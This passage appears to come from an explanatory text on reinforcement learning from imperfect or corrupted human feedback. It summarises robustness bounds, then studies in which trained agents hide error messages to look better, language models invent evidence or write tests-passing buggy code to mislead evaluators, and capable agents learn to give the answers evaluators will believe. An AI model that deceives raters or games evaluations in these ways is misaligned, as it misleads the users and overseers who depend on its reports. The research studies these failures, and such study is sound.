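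If the agent learns from a fixed set of answers and can't ask for more, it can protect itself by being pessimistic. Instead of one reward model, the program keeps a set 𝒞 of all the rewards that fit the answers reasonably well. It then looks for the policy π that does best under the least favourable of them:

maximise over π: the minimum over R in 𝒞 of [J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)]

J(π, R) is the average total reward of policy π if R is the true reward, and π₀ is a fixed reference policy. Subtracting J(π₀, R) removes the constant that preference comparisons cannot determine.

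Suppose every reward in the set gives a familiar behaviour between 4 and 6 points more than π₀, and gives the trick between 6 points less and 12 points more. The program's best guesses are 5 and 10, so an ordinary agent picks the trick. A pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, 4 and −6, and picks the familiar behaviour. The drawback is that it would make the same choice if the "trick" were a real improvement that nobody had rated.

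The set must also be wide enough to allow for wrong answers. Suppose clip A wins 70% of 1,000 recorded comparisons with clip B, and up to 5% of the records may be reversed. A's share before any reversals could be anywhere from 65% to 75%, so under Bradley-Terry at β = 1 the reward gap could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.10, even before we allow for chance variation. Chance variation adds a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Collecting 100,000 answers would reduce that to 0.14, but would not reduce the uncertainty of 5 points in either direction from possible reversals.

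*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) applies this approach to data in which someone has corrupted a share ε of the pairs by reversing the answer or altering the recorded behaviour. Its methods first estimate the reward and a confidence set, then find a pessimistic policy over that set. The paper describes them as the first with provable robustness for this problem. The guarantees depend on how well the recorded behaviour covers what a good policy would do.

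Earlier work on numerical rewards shows how quickly the loss can grow. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), the learned policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order

1/√n + ζ/n

for n records and a total amount of corruption ζ, if we leave out factors for the size of the problem. With 10,000 records, corruption of up to about 100 adds no more than the ordinary statistical error does. The paper also proves that no method can do much better on the second term in the worst case. If corruption is a fixed share of the data, so that ζ = εn, the second term is ε and more data don't reduce it. The theory requires ζ to be known, but the experiments treat the corresponding setting as something to tune.

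*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for several agents that learn from preferences. For n agents, m samples, episodes of H steps and d features, the shortfall is at most of the order

c · [H^(5/2) · n · d^(3/4) · √ε + H² · n · √(poly(d)/m)]

where poly(d) is some polynomial in d, and c grows when the data cover the relevant behaviour poorly. The loss from corruption grows with the square root of ε. Cutting the error rate from 4% to 1% therefore halves this part of the bound, whereas it would quarter a bound that grew in proportion to ε.

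These results do not contradict the claim that random slips cancel, because the guarantees allow an adversary to choose which records to corrupt. Robust DPO, for example, can recover the right reward from answers with a 20% flip rate, given enough data, but it assumes uniform flips at a known rate. The permanent loss under adversarial corruption comes from not knowing where the errors fall.

### Learning while the answers keep coming

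An agent that can keep asking has less reason to be pessimistic. It can try a behaviour that might be good and let the answers correct it. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, analyse an agent of this kind over K episodes. After each episode, M sources, such as raters or automatic judges, compare the agent's run with a run of a fixed reference policy. Each source may depart from an ideal rater, within a budget ω:

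Σ |source's probability of preferring the agent's run − ideal rater's probability| ≤ ω

The sum covers all K episodes, and the same budget applies to every source. Shi and colleagues measure performance by regret. In each episode, this is how much less likely the ideal rater is to prefer the agent's policy to the reference than to prefer the best policy to it. If the agent knows how its actions affect the environment, total regret is at most of the order

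d · √(K/M) + d · ω

where d is the number of reward features. The first term is the cost of chance errors, which more sources reduce. The second is the cost of consistent departures from the ideal, and more sources don't reduce it.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than the larger of √(K/M) and ω. To see why ω sets a limit, suppose the ideal rater would prefer a run with the right action 60% of the time and one with the wrong action 50% of the time, but every source gives 50:50 answers about both. The answers contain no information about which action is right, so an agent that guesses loses about 500 in total over 10,000 episodes, however many sources it consults. Regret per episode can become negligible only if the average departure from the ideal shrinks towards zero.

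An algorithm that ignores the departures can do far worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which its regret is of the order of ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With 10,000 episodes, 4 sources and ω = 10, an average departure of only 0.1 percentage points, this gives 1,000, compared with 60 for their own algorithm, ignoring d and other constants. The naive algorithm makes the same mistake as the agent that treated a 60% rater as right 95% of the time. It allows only for chance errors, so it can rule out the true preferences, and its optimism then makes it act on a biased estimate for many episodes. Shi and colleagues' algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it is more uncertain about.

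If the agent must also learn how the environment works, the bound gains a term that grows with √K and doesn't shrink with M, because more opinions about a run don't give the agent more experience of the environment. The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω, and if the true value is higher, the guarantee may fail. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how often real errors resemble its worst case.

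Wrong answers can matter even more when the agent has to avoid rare disasters. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, train an agent to maximise its average reward over the worst share α of its runs, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. An adversary may reverse up to C answers in K episodes. For a known environment, the main terms of their regret bound are

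(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d · C/(κ · α)

κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward gaps into answer probabilities. The loss from reversed answers grows in proportion to C and to 1/α. If α is 0.05, the first term is about 4.5 times as large as for an agent that maximises average reward (α = 1), and the second is 20 times as large. To see why, suppose the learned reward is 1 point too high on the worst 5% of runs. The average over all runs changes by only 0.05, but the average over the worst runs changes by a full point.

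The bound also gets weaker when some comparisons are easy. For a Bradley-Terry rater with β = 1, κ is about 0.1 if the reward gaps go up to 2 and about 0.007 if they go up to 5, so the larger gaps make both terms of the bound 16 times as large. Ni and Lai's algorithm limits the weight of an answer about features it has not yet measured well, and it sets this limit before the answer arrives. In experiments with four kinds of attack, it consistently had lower regret than a version that weighted every answer equally. As with the other guarantees, the user has to supply a maximum number of errors.

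### Raters who see only part of what happened

The bounds above assume that training does not affect raters' errors, but training can lead the agent towards situations in which raters make mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of an agent's behaviour, like the evaluators who approved a robot hand that was only in front of a ball. In the paper's model, raters form a belief about what happened and judge the behaviour by the reward they expect under that belief. If what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, then with unlimited answers the program learns how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

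One example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose half of its attempts succeed. A success is worth 5 points, a visible failure −3, and a hidden failure −4 because the user can't fix it. When the screen is blank, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The rater therefore gives a blank screen a rating of −0.8.

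| Policy | True average reward | How good it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −0.8 |
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Training on this rater's answers favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by making raters overestimate it more. Training would no longer favour hiding errors if the rater thought that more than 75% of blank screens concealed a failure.

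A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a successful installation also leaves the screen blank unless the agent prints a long log, which wastes the user's time, a loss of 1 point. The rater gives blank screens a low rating, so training favours printing the log every time. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent does something wasteful to correct the rater's underestimate of its work.

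They prove that whenever training of this kind produces a policy worse than the best one, at least one of the two problems is present. The trained policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is really worse, so the difference between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger than it is for the best policy. That difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the trained policy must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

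The result assumes that the rater keeps interpreting a blank screen the same way as the agent changes. A rater who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. They also show that modelling the rater's beliefs can help, but that in some cases even a perfect model of those beliefs leaves the true reward too uncertain to guarantee good behaviour. Lang and Forré later proposed modelling the beliefs in terms of features.

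### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. In the question task, 35 evaluators saw the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid participants more for correct judgements and did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

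The study used two reward models for the questions, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences in Chatbot Arena. For programming, it had too few human judgements, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
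|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions or problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. After training, the question-answering models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote less readable code that passed simple tests but still contained errors.

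The models are small by current standards and the evaluators were short of time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. But the direction of the effect matters for every method that assumes a fixed error rate. If ε had been set by measuring these evaluators before training, it would have been wrong by the end, because training changed the outputs they had to judge. The shopping chatbot that kept customers satisfied until they learned the outcome is another example, although a language model supplied its training comparisons.

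### When predicting the evaluator pays better than telling the truth

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves results about how an agent answers questions about the world in the limit of high capability, when an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. Suppose evaluators miss the flaw in 40% of faulty programs, at random. Their most likely verdict on any faulty program is still "faulty", so an agent that recognises the flaw does best to report it, and receives the reward 60% of the time.

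Now suppose that half of the faulty programs are short and half are long, and that evaluators miss the flaw in 10% of the short ones and 70% of the long ones. The overall error rate is still 40%. But an agent that calls the long programs correct and the short ones faulty earns the reward 80% of the time, while an honest agent still earns it 60% of the time. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, for some question Y in training,

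most likely verdict, given what the agent sees ≠ most likely truth, given what the agent sees

One theorem is that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, meaning that it gives the answer the evaluator will believe, even when its own best guess is different.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. "Robustly capable" means that the agent chooses the best policy under every change in the environment, which no real system does. The agent makes a single decision, and its answer affects nothing except its reward. The best policy must depend on what the environment is like, since otherwise the agent could succeed without an accurate model of the world. The agent and its developers must describe the world with the same variables. The theorem's conclusion may not apply to a less capable agent, because it hasn't learned the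 pattern in the evaluator's mistakes, but this exception no longer holds as the agent improves.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator even if the evaluator is always right in training, provided the evaluator would be wrong in some other situation. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator then give the same answers in training, so their behaviour there doesn't distinguish them. The result covers training strategies that are "indifferent", meaning that they may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. It shows that training isn't guaranteed to produce an honest agent, but doesn't establish how likely a dishonest one is.

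This second result might not apply to a strategy that favoured honest agents for some reason other than their behaviour. For example, developers could use interpretability methods to examine a model's internal workings and reward it for reporting what it believes. Nobody has shown that this works reliably, and Friedl and colleagues offer no solution. The problem would also disappear if the evaluator made no mistakes in any situation.

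Correcting the answers before training can help with the first result, because the agent learns to match the corrected versions. If evaluators are known to miss flaws in long programs, for example, the training software can reverse or discard their approvals of those programs. Giving evaluators better information, such as more thorough tests or a simulation of the consequences, has a similar effect. The theorem still applies to any learnable mistakes that remain, and a more capable agent may find patterns in them that its developers have missed.
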